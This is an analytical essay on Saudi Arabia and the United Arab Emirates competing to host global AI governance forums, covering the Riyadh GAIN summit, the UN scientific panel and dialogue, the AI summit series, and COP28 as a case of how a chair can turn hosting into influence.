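# Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as rival hosts of global AI governance

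## The forums where AI rules are discussed, and the two states' players in them

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are neighbouring Gulf monarchies that put a good part of their oil and gas wealth into artificial intelligence. Both also spend money and diplomatic effort on hosting the meetings, centres and summits where states discuss rules for AI. Saudi Arabia runs the Global AI Summit (GAIN) in Riyadh and pays for ICAIRE, an AI ethics centre in the same city that works under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The Emirates have mostly joined meetings that others started, namely the United Nations' talks on AI and a series of intergovernmental AI summits that they will co-chair in 2027 and host in 2028.

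A host hopes for convening power, the ability to bring the parties that matter to its own table and influence what they discuss and agree there. India gave an example in February 2026, when it held an AI summit in New Delhi. The endorsers listed beneath the closing declaration include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Getting those six governments to endorse one text on any subject is an achievement, but it is harder to tell from the list how far India influenced what they agreed.

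Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model such as Grok, from the US company xAI, counts only until newer models surpass it. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, said in an interview republished by allAfrica that the frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China. Neither Gulf state is among them, which is presumably part of why hosting appeals to both.

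Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for instance through weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. For example, a model could help a small group make and spread a dangerous virus. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. In a July 2026 statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

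### What each forum can and cannot decide

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. New Delhi hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, as Nolan noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The series has no treaty behind it. A government offers to host and invites the others, and at the end most of those present endorse a declaration. The New Delhi declaration has 92 endorsers: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. They "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI and "recognize" a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI, and the drafters called most such items "voluntary". A state could endorse the whole declaration and then do nothing without breaking any obligation. That probably suited the American delegation,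 which cautioned in New Delhi against centralised global control of generative AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*.

The series has produced at least one working structure. Several governments now run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks (some states say "security" instead of "safety"). The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, counts this network among the most tangible policy innovations of the series. She is sympathetic to such efforts, since she heads the Partnership on AI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, and co-led the safety session at the UN's Geneva meeting. Still, it is hard to name many other results of the series that fit her description.

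The UN track has two parts, both based on the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Panel summarises existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can therefore tell governments how strong the evidence of deceptive AI behaviour is, but they have no mandate to recommend a response. The Panel's remit excludes military AI. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and, according to Xinhua, described a problem facing all the forums: policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be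 too late.

The other part is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments talk to each other and to companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, directly after the Panel's report, and meets again in New York in 2027, for no more than two days each time. Every government has a seat, but the Geneva meeting was not required to produce a negotiated agreement. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics of a Dialogue and draft a summary afterwards. In 2026 these were Tammsaar and Egriselda López of El Salvador. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) quotes Tammsaar invoking "the convening power of the UN" and hoping for "AI's San Francisco moment". States signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945, a more substantial outcome than a co-chairs' summary.

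The 2027 co-chairs have a harder job. The UN General Assembly wants them to consult governments and reach "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. The review will take place during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and the Assembly may use it to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. Both also have to work within existing UN resources. The Assembly encourages states and companies that can afford it to make voluntary, publicly declared contributions, for instance by paying for delegates from poorer countries to travel. A wealthy government could help in this way without holding any office.

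The Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before Geneva. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access to computing) first; most other groups put safety first. A Gulf host would therefore find it easier to win governments' support by offering computing power to developing countries than by proposing to spend the two days on catastrophic risk.

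UNESCO's work on AI focuses on ethics. Its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, which made frontier models a subject for heads of government. The recommendation asks states to act and to report on what they have done, but it does not bind them, and UNESCO cannot license AI models or stop companies from releasing them. ICAIRE in Riyadh is a UNESCO Category 2 centre, which means that Saudi Arabia set it up and funds it, and that it works under UNESCO's auspices without being part of UNESCO.

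The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, and neither Saudi Arabia nor the Emirates belongs to it. Its members adopted AI principles in 2019, again as a recommendation, and its staff collect data on national AI policies. Non-members can take part in its AI work through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which grew out of the G7 and now works with the OECD on research and non-binding policy advice. Saudi Arabia announced in New Delhi that it had joined GPAI, according to Indiplomacy's *SDAIA spearheads Kingdom’s rise in global AI governance bodies*. It was the first Arab country to do so, according to Libertad Digital's *Global AI Summit (GAIN) presenta en Mobile World Congress su visión* (2026), a promotional piece. Riyadh's own summit is also non-binding, according to the entry *Global AI Summit* (2025) in the OECD's policy database, which lists it as a major event.

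Most of what these forums produce is non-binding, and none of them can oblige a company to test, delay or withhold a frontier model. Binding rules come from national regulation and from contracts and agreements between particular governments, and countries with advanced AI sectors have written most of them. Non-binding texts can still have effects. The August 2025 resolution imposes almost nothing on any state, but it created the Panel, which has 40 scientists and is due to report every year.

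### Who acts for Saudi Arabia and who for the Emirates

Saudi Arabia's main diplomatic player is the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which organises GAIN and represents the kingdom on AI abroad. A royal decree created it on 30 August 2019 and linked it directly to the prime minister, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025). The prime minister is now Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who also chairs SDAIA's board, as Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA President* records. Under him, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, represents the authority abroad. He was the kingdom's representative at the New Delhi summit, according to The Indian Awaaz's *SDAIA President Dr. Abdullah Alghamdi to represent Saudi Arabia* (2026).

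Diplomacy is only a small part of what SDAIA does. It holds the state's data, runs government cloud services and launched the kingdom's Covid-19 apps. One of its three sub-bodies, the National Information Center, used to belong to the interior ministry. Security officials also held half the seats on SDAIA's first board. The eight members listed in Ajel News' *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) were the interior minister, the national security adviser, the heads of general intelligence and state security, and four officials with economic portfolios. SDAIA makes domestic rules too, including a national AI risk framework described in Elshaeri's *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (2026).

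Humain, a state AI company launched in May 2025, runs the business side. It builds data centres and develops ALLaM, an Arabic language model. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51 percent of Humain and the state oil company Aramco owns 49 percent, after a deal the two closed in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. The crown prince chairs the fund, so Humain, too, ultimately answers to him. Humain also helps SDAIA put on GAIN. Abdullah Al-Swaha, the communications minister, uses what Humain can provide to attract foreign AI companies. In San Francisco he offered them computing capacity, capital and customers, and cited Humain's partnership with xAI to deploy Grok in the kingdom, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access*.

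The Emirati arrangement involves more people. The Emirates are a federation of seven monarchies, with the ruler of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, as president and the ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as prime minister. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, works for both. In June 2026 the prime minister made him chairman of a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet and takes over the work of three older offices, including Al Olama's AI office, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. A month later Al Olama attended the UN Dialogue in Geneva on behalf of the president, according to an official statement that Zawya carried.

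The UAE's AI companies and laboratories are mainly in Abu Dhabi. G42 is the emirate's leading AI company. Its group chief executive is Peng Xiao, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, has long chaired it. Xiao told a Dubai conference in October 2026 that the country could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). Humain has almost the same ambition for Saudi Arabia. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory best known for the Falcon family of openly released language models, answers to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, not to Al Olama.

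In both countries, the officials at these conferences answer almost directly to the ruling family, and no parliament can block a decision, so the host can act quickly. The same leadership can offer a visiting AI executive a data centre, an investment and a place on the summit stage. The host also has an interest in the result, because it owns AI companies that strict rules could hurt.

### What the hosting might be for

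One thing the two governments may gain from the effort is a better reputation. Hosting the world's AI talks makes a state look modern and responsible to investors, to engineers it wants to recruit and to governments that might otherwise avoid close ties. Emirati officials make much the same case. When they announced the 2027 and 2028 summits, *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), published by the state news agency WAM, presented the double role as a sign of "growing international trust" in the country's approach. Because WAM is state-run, this is better evidence of what the government wants people to think than of what other governments think.

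The other candidate is a voice on catastrophic risk, meaning influence over whether and how states and companies guard against the worst that frontier AI could do. Alghamdi, in his remarks on the kingdom's Year of Artificial Intelligence, mentioned both aims together, a global technology hub and an influential voice in international discussions. But a host can gain the reputation even if the delegates agree on nothing, while it has a voice on catastrophic risk only if somebody who builds or regulates frontier AI, most likely in the United States or China, acts differently because of what happened in Riyadh, Geneva or Abu Dhabi.

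## How hosting a meeting can turn into influence

A government that hosts a summit usually provides the venue and guest list and also chairs the talks, but different countries can take on these roles. At COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, Türkiye held the presidency while Australia led the negotiations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Nearly all the influence over a text comes from chairing the talks. A state that only pays for the venue can still meet the people who attend, which matters more in AI than in most fields because so few companies build frontier models.

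In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, Tallberg (2006) explains why governments let one of their number run a negotiation even though they guard their authority. Without a chair, the agenda gets too full or keeps changing, states hide what they would accept and so miss deals that would suit them all, and nobody can speak for the group to outsiders.

### Before, during and after the meeting

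A host begins to exert influence months before the meeting, when it picks the date, the themes and, in the AI summit series, the guests. This is agenda control, the power to decide which questions delegates discuss, in what order and with whom. Tallberg points out that structuring an agenda is not neutral, because giving priority to some issues pushes others back.

During the preparations, delegations also tell the chair in private how far they could compromise, which they would not tell each other. If twenty governments do this, the chair may be the only person who knows whether a deal is possible.

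Once the meeting opens, the chair decides who speaks, when the full room breaks into small groups and when a session ends. There may be dozens of rival proposals by then, so delegates often let the chair write a single text for everyone to work from. The power to write that text and broker changes to it is called drafting control. It is valuable because the other parties then spend their time amending the chair's wording instead of promoting their own.

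Tallberg's theory covers events only up to the agreement, but the host continues to work after that. It publishes the summary and, if it has planned ahead, announces a body or report with funding and a deadline. If the body lasts, it can keep working after ministers lose interest in the subject.

Access means regular contact with the people who decide how companies build, release and control frontier AI. It can begin at any stage, and it depends least on the rules of procedure. According to Tallberg, chairs also negotiate with outsiders on the group's behalf. A host that approached OpenAI, the US developer, with a mandate from 90 governments would be a serious negotiating partner. The AI summits' voluntary declarations give hosts no such mandate, so a host speaks only for itself when it talks to companies.

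### What a chair can shift

Suppose three states are negotiating how strictly governments should test AI models, on a scale from 0 (no tests) to 10 (very strict tests). The first would accept anything from 0 to 4, the second anything from 2 to 7 and the third anything from 3 to 10. If all three must agree, the deal must fall between 3 and 4. A chair that knows these limits can steer the group to 4 if it prefers strict tests or to 3 if it doesn't, but it cannot get 6. If two votes out of three are enough, the possible deals run from 2 to 7, which gives the chair far more room to steer the outcome.

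Tallberg separates two effects in this example. The chair makes the talks more efficient by finding a deal that the parties would have missed, and it may also shift the result towards its own preference. Only the second effect should be called influence, and a consensus rule severely limits it. If the first state would accept nothing above 2, no deal exists and the chair can only keep order.

*Leadership in the European Convention (2007)* describes how the chairman of the Convention, which drafted a constitution for the European Union in 2002 and 2003, lost his influence. The rules of procedure at first let him lead by setting the agenda, but he lost that ability when the talks turned to the EU's institutions and became an ordinary negotiation that needed unanimity.

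Besides the decision rule, Blavoukos and Bourantonis (2011), in *Chairs as policy entrepreneurs in multilateral negotiations*, say a chair has more influence when it has a broad or vague mandate, private information, political support and legitimacy, and weak supervision by the other parties. They studied four UN negotiations in which every party could block a result, including the Law of the Sea conference and the transfer of the Soviet Union's Security Council seat to Russia. In all four, the chair promoted its own ideas, with mixed success. However, they chose cases with an active chair, so we can't infer from these cases how often chairs behave this way.

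How a chair gets the job matters too. Tallberg expects states to give a chair more freedom when the job rotates, since everyone gets a turn. He expects them to look for ways to control a chair they elect, for instance by appointing two co-chairs who have reason to watch each other. The UN's AI Dialogue has two co-chairs, and so will the 2027 AI summit.

By these standards, an AI summit gives its host both advantages and disadvantages. The host benefits from a vague mandate and loose supervision. No formal rule requires consensus, so a government that dislikes the declaration can decline to sign without stopping the others. But a declaration on frontier AI matters little unless the countries that build it sign, which gives the United States and China something close to a veto. The host also knows less about the technology than some of its guests do. Chairs normally learn the subject from a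 permanent secretariat, but each AI summit host has to assemble its own team.

A chair may want status rather than influence. Blavoukos and Bourantonis compare chairs to entrepreneurs who invest in a proposal and hope for a return, which can be a policy, higher status or a better reputation. Status especially appeals to small and middle-sized states, which have no huge army or market to give them rank. A presidency seats their minister above those of much larger countries for a few days. A host earns that status by getting an agreement, largely regardless of what it contains, and Blavoukos and Bourantonis note that chairs sometimes sacrifice their own material interests for a breakthrough. A host that badly wants a success is therefore likely to accept whatever wording the big powers will sign.

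### Britain at Bletchley Park

Britain had most of the favourable conditions when it held the first AI summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. As the first host, it could choose both the subject and the guests. It chose frontier AI safety as the subject, and the first roundtable dealt with the misuse of frontier models. The wider group of countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day.

On the second day, Britain took up testing with a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten company names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China, which had endorsed the declaration the day before, is not on the list, and neither is any Gulf state. Leaving China out presumably made agreement easier, but it also meant that one of the two leading AI powers had promised nothing on testing.

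The document is a chair's statement, in which the host records what the participants have "recognised". It takes less bargaining than a declaration and commits the participants to less. In a press release, the UK government described the result as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for the safety of frontier models. Governments got "a role in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs", but no company took on a duty to wait for anyone's approval. The governments were also to work towards shared standards "in due course".

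Two results of the Bletchley summit have lasted: the AI Safety Institute and the International AI Safety Report. Britain set up and paid for the institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 and still tests frontier models in 2026. The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an independent "State of the Science" report on what frontier AI can do and how it might cause harm, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). This became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, has led the work from the start, and the second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Governments have since given the UN panel a similar task.

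Britain owes only part of this to hosting. It could have founded the institute without the summit, but at the summit the main developers publicly promised to work with governments on testing, and the event gave other governments a model to copy. The summit mattered more for the report, because a British report would have looked like British policy. Britain also started from a strong position, with Google DeepMind's headquarters in London and enough researchers to staff an institute, so a host without these advantages could hold the same event and gain less from it.

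Britain lost control of the agenda when its turn as host ended. The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi gave a prominent place to spreading access to AI. Tallberg warns that rotating the chair can cause this kind of discontinuity. The institute and the report have therefore done more for Britain's original subject than the declaration has.

### The Emirates at COP28

The Emirates' best claim to have influenced a global agreement is COP28, the climate talks held in Dubai in late 2023. Nearly every country agreed there to "transition away from fossil fuels", a first in 28 years of these negotiations, according to Carbon Brief's *COP28* (2023). The conference president, Sultan Al Jaber, also ran ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. The talks work by consensus, so any oil producer could have blocked the text.

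Al Jaber's team used its control of the agenda well. On the first day it secured agreement on a fund for climate damage in poorer countries. It also avoided the usual fight over adopting the agenda by removing items on mountains and trade measures and promising to deal with them elsewhere. Campaigner Catherine Abreu told Carbon Brief that these early successes left space for a fight over fossil fuels.

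That fight went through five drafts. Co-chairs from Britain and Singapore produced the first two, which mostly collected what everyone wanted. By 8 December the text had 159 options in 27 pages, including four versions of a fossil fuel phase-out and a fifth option that left the subject out. On 11 December the presidency issued a text of its own, which replaced the phase-out with a list of actions that countries "could" take. The EU, the United States and the small island states condemned it.

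Majid Al Suwaidi, the conference's director-general, said the next day that the presidency had expected the anger and wanted the text to "spark conversations". That is easy to say afterwards, but a senior American official also thought the draft had brought countries together by being unacceptable to nearly all of them, whether or not Al Jaber meant it to. *How the world's first deal to ditch fossil fuels was forged* (Dlouhy, Millan and Ainger, 2023) reports the official's view and draws on interviews with a dozen negotiators. In a closed meeting, the delegations listed the draft's faults in turn, and the presidency learned a good deal about what each of them would accept.

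In their account, much of the credit belongs to other people. The words "transition away from" came from a recent communiqué of the Pacific Islands Forum. The final text also used language from an understanding that John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, the American and Chinese climate envoys, had reached in California the month before. Kerry, Xie and the EU traded concessions alongside the presidency. Early in the conference, the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, had ruled out a phase-down. Just after midnight on the last night, he joined the talks and persuaded a group of developing countries, including India and China, that they could accept the deal. A European negotiator quoted in Al-Monitor's *Hasty gavel and standing ovation bring down COP28 curtain* (2023) called the Saudi assent "surprising".

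Al Jaber declared the text adopted within hours of the final draft's release. The small island states complained that they had not been in the room.

The presidency can fairly take credit for keeping fossil fuels on the agenda, forcing the parties to reveal their positions and helping to persuade the oil producers, but not for the wording or the understanding between Washington and Beijing. María Susana Muhamad, Colombia's environment minister, gave Al Jaber more credit, saying she did not think anybody else could have done what he did.

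Her view is also the usual reply to the objection that an oil executive should not have been given the job. More than 100 US lawmakers and members of the European Parliament had called for Al Jaber's removal in May 2023. Shortly before the summit, the BBC and the Centre for Climate Reporting used leaked briefing documents to allege that the Emirates planned to pursue oil and gas deals through their role as host. Al Jaber called the allegations false. Many of his harshest critics later said their fears had proved unfounded, according to Salon's *How an oil executive led the world to an agreement* (2023).

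The reply answers the fear that he would keep fossil fuels out of the text, but not the charge about the deals, since a chair can deliver an agreement and do business on the side. The text is hard to read as evidence either way. It leaves room for natural gas and carbon capture, as the industry wanted, but because the agreement needed consensus, the Saudis could probably have got that from any president. With his reputation in danger, Al Jaber needed an agreement that mentioned fossil fuels, so the scandal may even have improved the result. Teresa Ribera, then Spain's environmental transition minister, told Dlouhy and colleagues that being accountable for the result was "a very important incentive" for him.

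The agreement has since become a reference point that countries argue over. UN DESA's *Belém COP30 delivers climate finance boost* reports that more than 80 countries wanted a roadmap away from fossil fuels at COP30 in 2025, but the adopted text only refers back to the "UAE Consensus", as the Dubai decision is now called. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that COP31 ended without an overall agreement and that the central dispute was whether to reaffirm the Dubai commitment.

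Accounts of that failure differ. Sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) also blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network. The EU says it could not support a text that ignored the role of fossil fuels. Either way, Türkiye and Australia had the same powers between them as Al Jaber had in Dubai. Türkiye tried three compromise texts, and none worked. A chair seems to make a difference mainly when the big parties are already close to a deal.

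### One demand, followed through the four channels

Suppose a state without a frontier laboratory is hosting the next AI summit and wants governments to test every frontier model before release.

A host can shape the agenda by scheduling a session on testing for the first morning, inviting the AI safety institutes to present their findings and seating the heads of the laboratories opposite them. But it cannot make the United States or China send anyone with the authority to negotiate. It also has to keep the other guests interested, for instance by offering poorer countries the means to run their own tests.

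Getting a firm commitment into the agreed text is harder. The host might begin with "governments will test frontier models before release". The United States warned in New Delhi against centralised global control of AI, so it would probably ask to change "will" to "may" and add the word "voluntary". China might accept only tests by its own officials. After a few rounds, the sentence would look much like the one from Bletchley, in which governments have a role in seeing that testing occurs. The host could instead publish a stricter chair's statement with a dozen willing governments, but most or all of them would have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction.

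The host can use its money to help build a lasting institution by paying for a testing centre, researchers and shared tests that other institutes use. The centre could examine any model available for download and buy ordinary access to other released models. But the demand was for tests before release, and only the developer can provide access to a model it has not released.

Testing then depends on access to the models. A developer might hand over an unreleased model because its government expects it to, because the testers find faults that it wants to fix, or because it wants something from the host. Britain can offer skilled testers. A Gulf state could offer capital and computing power, and it might write a testing clause into a data centre contract, but its access would then come from the contract rather than from hosting the summit. It could also require tests before anyone sells a model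 on its territory, but a developer that found this inconvenient could launch there later, or not at all, and still sell the model elsewhere.

### Four tests

Each channel leaves traces that an outsider can check, and they look different when a host has only gained a better reputation.

1. For agenda control, look at the next meeting. Any host can put catastrophic risk on its own programme. It has influenced the agenda if the question is still there a year later under a host that did not care about it beforehand.

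2. For drafting control, compare the first draft with the last and both with what the main parties had said in public. The host has influence if a sentence that it wanted survives although the United States, China or another major party had opposed it, and if negotiators from other countries credit the host with the change. COP28 passes only in part, because the Saudis did accept language on fossil fuels but the presidency shares the credit with several others. The test is easier to run on climate talks, where the drafts are public, than on AI summits, where they usually are not.

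3. For a lasting institution, wait two years and then ask whether it still has staff and a budget, and whether anyone outside the host country uses its work. An opening ceremony and a memorandum of understanding do not count. The British institute passes.

4. For access, find something that a developer or its home government did differently after talking to the host. It might have handed over a model before release, reported an incident that it could have kept quiet or delayed a launch. A chief executive's speech at the summit is no evidence of this, and neither is a new data centre, since a company may want the host's money and electricity without taking its advice on safety.

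## Riyadh's own Global AI Summit

Saudi Arabia does not have to bid for GAIN or share the chair with another country. SDAIA picks the dates, themes and speakers and publishes the results, so the kingdom has more control over the agenda than any host in the AI summit series. The drawback is that GAIN has no member states, no government has to send anyone, and the guests do not negotiate a closing declaration. When governments have agreed on a text at GAIN, they have done so as members of another organisation that used the event as a venue.

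### What goes into the event

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is the patron of the summit's fourth edition. His patronage makes it hard for Saudi ministers and state companies to stay away, and it gives foreign companies that want Saudi contracts a good reason to attend.

The guest list is much broader than Bletchley's. SDAIA promised government leaders, policymakers, chief executives of major technology firms, researchers and innovators, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's AI authority announces details of 2026 GAIN summit* (2025). GAIN is also partly a trade fair. In 2024, visitors could see AI-generated avatars and artwork and have robots serve them drinks.

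SDAIA marketed its Global AI Summit (GAIN) with a dedicated pavilion at MWC Barcelona, a large annual technology show, in March 2026. Leaders MENA's *GAIN Unveils 4th Edition Vision in Barcelona Ahead of Riyadh Summit* (2026) names Humain as SDAIA's partner for the fourth edition. Humain, an AI company founded after the third edition, is now helping to organise a summit whose guests are potential customers.

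Alghamdi, SDAIA's president, has been fairly open that the summit is partly about reputation. In a statement printed in Okaz (*تحت رعاية ولي العهد.. «سدايا» تنظم القمة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي*), he said the summit confirms the kingdom's ability to organise major world events and called Saudi Arabia an active partner in the global AI race.

### The editions of 2020, 2022 and 2024

The first Global AI Summit took place online on 21 and 22 October 2020, while Saudi Arabia held the G20 presidency. The government used it to launch a national strategy for data and AI. The kingdom wanted to rank among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, train 20,000 specialists and attract $20 billion in investment, according to MEED's *Saudi Arabia signs agreements focusing on artificial intelligence*. Under the strategy, it also aimed to lead the global dialogue on AI, three years before the Bletchley Park summit.

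Most of the deals that year were commercial. Arab News' *At Global AI Summit, Saudi Arabia launches new policy, signs tech agreements* (2020) reports that Saudi bodies signed with Huawei on Arabic language technology, Alibaba on smart cities, and IBM on health care and energy. Two agreements with international organisations looked more like diplomacy. The World Bank and SDAIA promised to help developing countries write AI policies, starting in Africa, according to a press release carried by ANSA (2020). SDAIA also signed a memorandum of understanding with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia announces collaboration with ITU to support global AI cooperation* (2020) quotes Alghamdi as saying that no official framework yet existed to support countries' readiness for AI.

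Both projects reappeared at later editions. In 2022 Saudi Arabia announced that it would join the World Bank's Digital Development Partnership, which helps bring AI to developing countries. In 2024 the organisers listed a partnership with the ITU to develop a global framework for AI readiness, an idea the two sides had already raised in 2020. A tally of GAIN's announcements would therefore count some intentions twice.

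The second edition, in September 2022, attracted about 15,000 people and more than 200 speakers from 90 countries, according to Siasat's *Saudi: Global Artificial Intelligence summit wraps up in Riyadh*. Participants signed more than 40 agreements and memorandums. In the main training scheme, SDAIA and Google Cloud promised free courses for 25,000 women over five years. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), a group of states that works on the digital economy, adopted a declaration on AI.

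For the third edition, from 10 to 12 September 2024, the organisers' own figures are roughly twice as high. SDAIA's closing press release, AAP's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action to Guarantee AI Innovation* (2024), lists more than 30,000 delegates, more than 450 speakers from 100 countries, over 80 agreements and memorandums, and over 25 launches and announcements. These figures are decent evidence that many people came, but little evidence of whether anyone with power over frontier AI was among them or how many of the agreements led to anything.

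SDAIA singled out three deals with companies in 2024. Microsoft Arabia would work on Arabic language models, IBM on a centre for generative AI and Nvidia on the kingdom's computing infrastructure. The Nvidia project involved 5,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Concludes GAIN Summit in Riyadh with Local, Int'l Agreements*. SDAIA also presented the ALLaM language model and agreed with the education ministry to bring it into schools.

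Participants signed more than 120 agreements in 2022 and 2024 combined. The summit's outputs are mostly commercial deals, followed by training schemes, with few governance texts. The governance texts that SDAIA has publicised most are the DCO's declaration, a charter for the Islamic world, guidelines on deepfakes and the agreement with UNESCO on ICAIRE.

The commercial deals may not give Riyadh much access to the people who build frontier models. Microsoft Arabia is a regional branch, and Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud rent out computing services. Their managers want Saudi customers and probably have little say over when their parent companies release a new model.

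### The DCO's declaration of 2022

Seven states, including Saudi Arabia, founded the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) in 2020. Its ministers held a roundtable during the Global AI Summit on 13 September 2022 and adopted the Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration there, according to Arab News' *Global digital body DCO pledges during Riyadh summit to promote social prosperity* (2022).

All eleven members at the time signed: Bahrain, Cyprus, Djibouti, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. The Emirates are not among them, nor are the United States, China or any other country with a leading AI developer.

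The declaration has seven "pillars", which SDAIA summarised in AAP's *Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) announces Riyadh AI Declaration* (2022). The signatories want to close the digital divide, empower poorer communities, promote digital development, ensure fairness, drive innovation, use AI against climate change and cooperate internationally. The declaration also lists action areas for members, such as teaching people about AI, improving digital infrastructure and adopting "comprehensive AI ethical guidelines".

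It is hard to imagine a government refusing to sign this. The goals are reasonable, but SDAIA's summary contains no deadlines, budgets or reporting duties, so it would be difficult to show that a member had broken its commitments. The clause on ethical guidelines comes closest to regulation, but it does not specify what the guidelines should contain.

There seems to have been little follow-up. The DCO returned to GAIN in 2024 to launch a centre for generative AI, but SDAIA did not mention the declaration in its closing release. The DCO still operates, and Riyadh, as a founding member, can use it again to put a text before a group of friendly governments without a larger power's permission.

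### The Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World

More has come of the charter. It comes from the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), which has 53 member states and does for the Islamic world roughly what UNESCO does globally. ICESCO started the project without GAIN. In December 2022 its Executive Council met in Rabat and told it to prepare an AI charter that would also cover the metaverse, the virtual worlds that technology companies were promoting at the time.

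According to ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), experts discussed the main principles in September 2023, and ICESCO presented the project in May 2024 at another SDAIA event in Riyadh. Officials and experts from 23 member states met in Muscat in July, and a workshop for Africa and Latin America followed in Rabat at the end of August. SDAIA helped to finalise the text. ICESCO and SDAIA launched the charter at GAIN less than two weeks after the Rabat workshop, in a session called "Strategic Governance of AI between Legislation and Ethics", according to a press release in The Manila Times (2024).

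ICESCO, which is based in Rabat, had worked for almost two years on what it called the Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter. At GAIN the text became the Riyadh Charter, a clear gain in reputation for the Saudi hosts.

ICESCO argues that another charter is needed because existing ones ignore local cultures, stay too general and fail to separate public from commercial uses of AI. Under its own principles, AI should respect human dignity and fairness, developers and users should act responsibly, and institutions should keep AI under human control, account for its effects and provide compensation when it causes harm. The charter also includes "precautionary prudence", meaning that people should introduce AI cautiously to avoid unintended harm, and a new principle of "truth and authenticity".

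Compensation would be a serious demand if a state wrote it into law, but the recommendations are much softer. ICESCO lists training programmes, a network of research centres and an annual conference of ministers. It also says that the charter is not meant to infringe on academic, industrial or commercial liberties, which probably reassured members hoping to attract AI companies.

When ICESCO (2025) announced an agreement with SDAIA to put the charter into practice, it gave a more familiar list of principles: fairness, privacy, safety, transparency, accountability, humanity, and social and environmental benefits. This list no longer includes caution and truth, and it sounds much like the general principles that ICESCO had complained about. SDAIA had published its own ethics principles in 2022, so the change may reflect SDAIA's role in writing the final text, but two short summaries are weak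 evidence of who wrote which parts.

All 53 ICESCO members approved the charter at a meeting in Tunisia, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). The vote came about six months after the launch, so ICESCO's governing body had not yet approved the text when it was presented at GAIN in 2024. As an ICESCO member, the Emirates backed a charter named after their rival's capital, and presumably saw little disadvantage in doing so.

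The follow-up since then includes an index that ICESCO launched in Baku, which is meant to measure its members' readiness for AI and their progress in adopting it. Leaders MENA's *Riyadh Charter Launches Islamic World AI Readiness Index* reports that an SDAIA spokesman said there that the index would turn the charter's principles into indicators and standards. The index could help a ministry plan, but a country could presumably score well without ever checking a powerful model for dangerous abilities.

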